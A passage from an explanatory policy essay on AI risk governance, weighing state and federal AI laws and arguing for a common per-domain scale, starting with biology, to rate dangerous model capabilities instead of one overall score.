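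State rules may not last. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law, but members of both houses of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the House version. The Senate version would also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026).

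### One public scale or separate ratings

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each developer set its own thresholds, so "reached" at Larch could mean something quite different from "reached" at another company. A common public scale, like the Torino scale for asteroids, would let people compare models and might reduce confusion over terms such as "Level 3", "Critical" and "low".

The Torino scale works because every asteroid threatens the same kind of harm, whereas help with a biological weapon and skill at hacking can't be measured in a common unit. A model that was dangerous only in biology could get the same overall number as one that was dangerous only in cybersecurity, even though companies that sell DNA would need to respond to the first and software maintainers to the second.

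Using the highest of a model's separate ratings as its overall rating would avoid weighing one danger against another. But the overall rating would stop being informative once models reached the top level in one domain, as Astra has in cybersecurity. If Astra's successor were equally good at hacking and far more dangerous in biology, its overall rating would be the same.

Safeguards also work better against some risks than others. In Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek's model, extra guardrails improved resistance to attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, so an average would have hidden where protection was weakest.

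Anthropic's first policy used something close to a single scale. As GovAI describes, it arranged the required protections in a series of AI Safety Levels. The current policy has a separate threshold for each threat and requires an argument about each one. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and accepts that developers may therefore disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

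The better choice is a common scale within each domain, with no overall total. Developers could begin with biology, where OpenAI and Anthropic already have similar thresholds for models that help people with little training make known weapons. They would need to agree on one definition of the threshold, a minimum elicitation effort and the meaning of "not ruled out". An outside body should make the final decision, because companies negotiating among themselves would have a reason to set the threshold above what their current models can do.

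Until such a scale exists, developers can make narrower comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum describes *relative capability assessments*, in which testers compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Another company could report that its model exploited twice as many flaws as Wren 2 when both were tested on the same set under the same conditions. Readers could use that comparison even if the two companies disagreed about where the danger begins.
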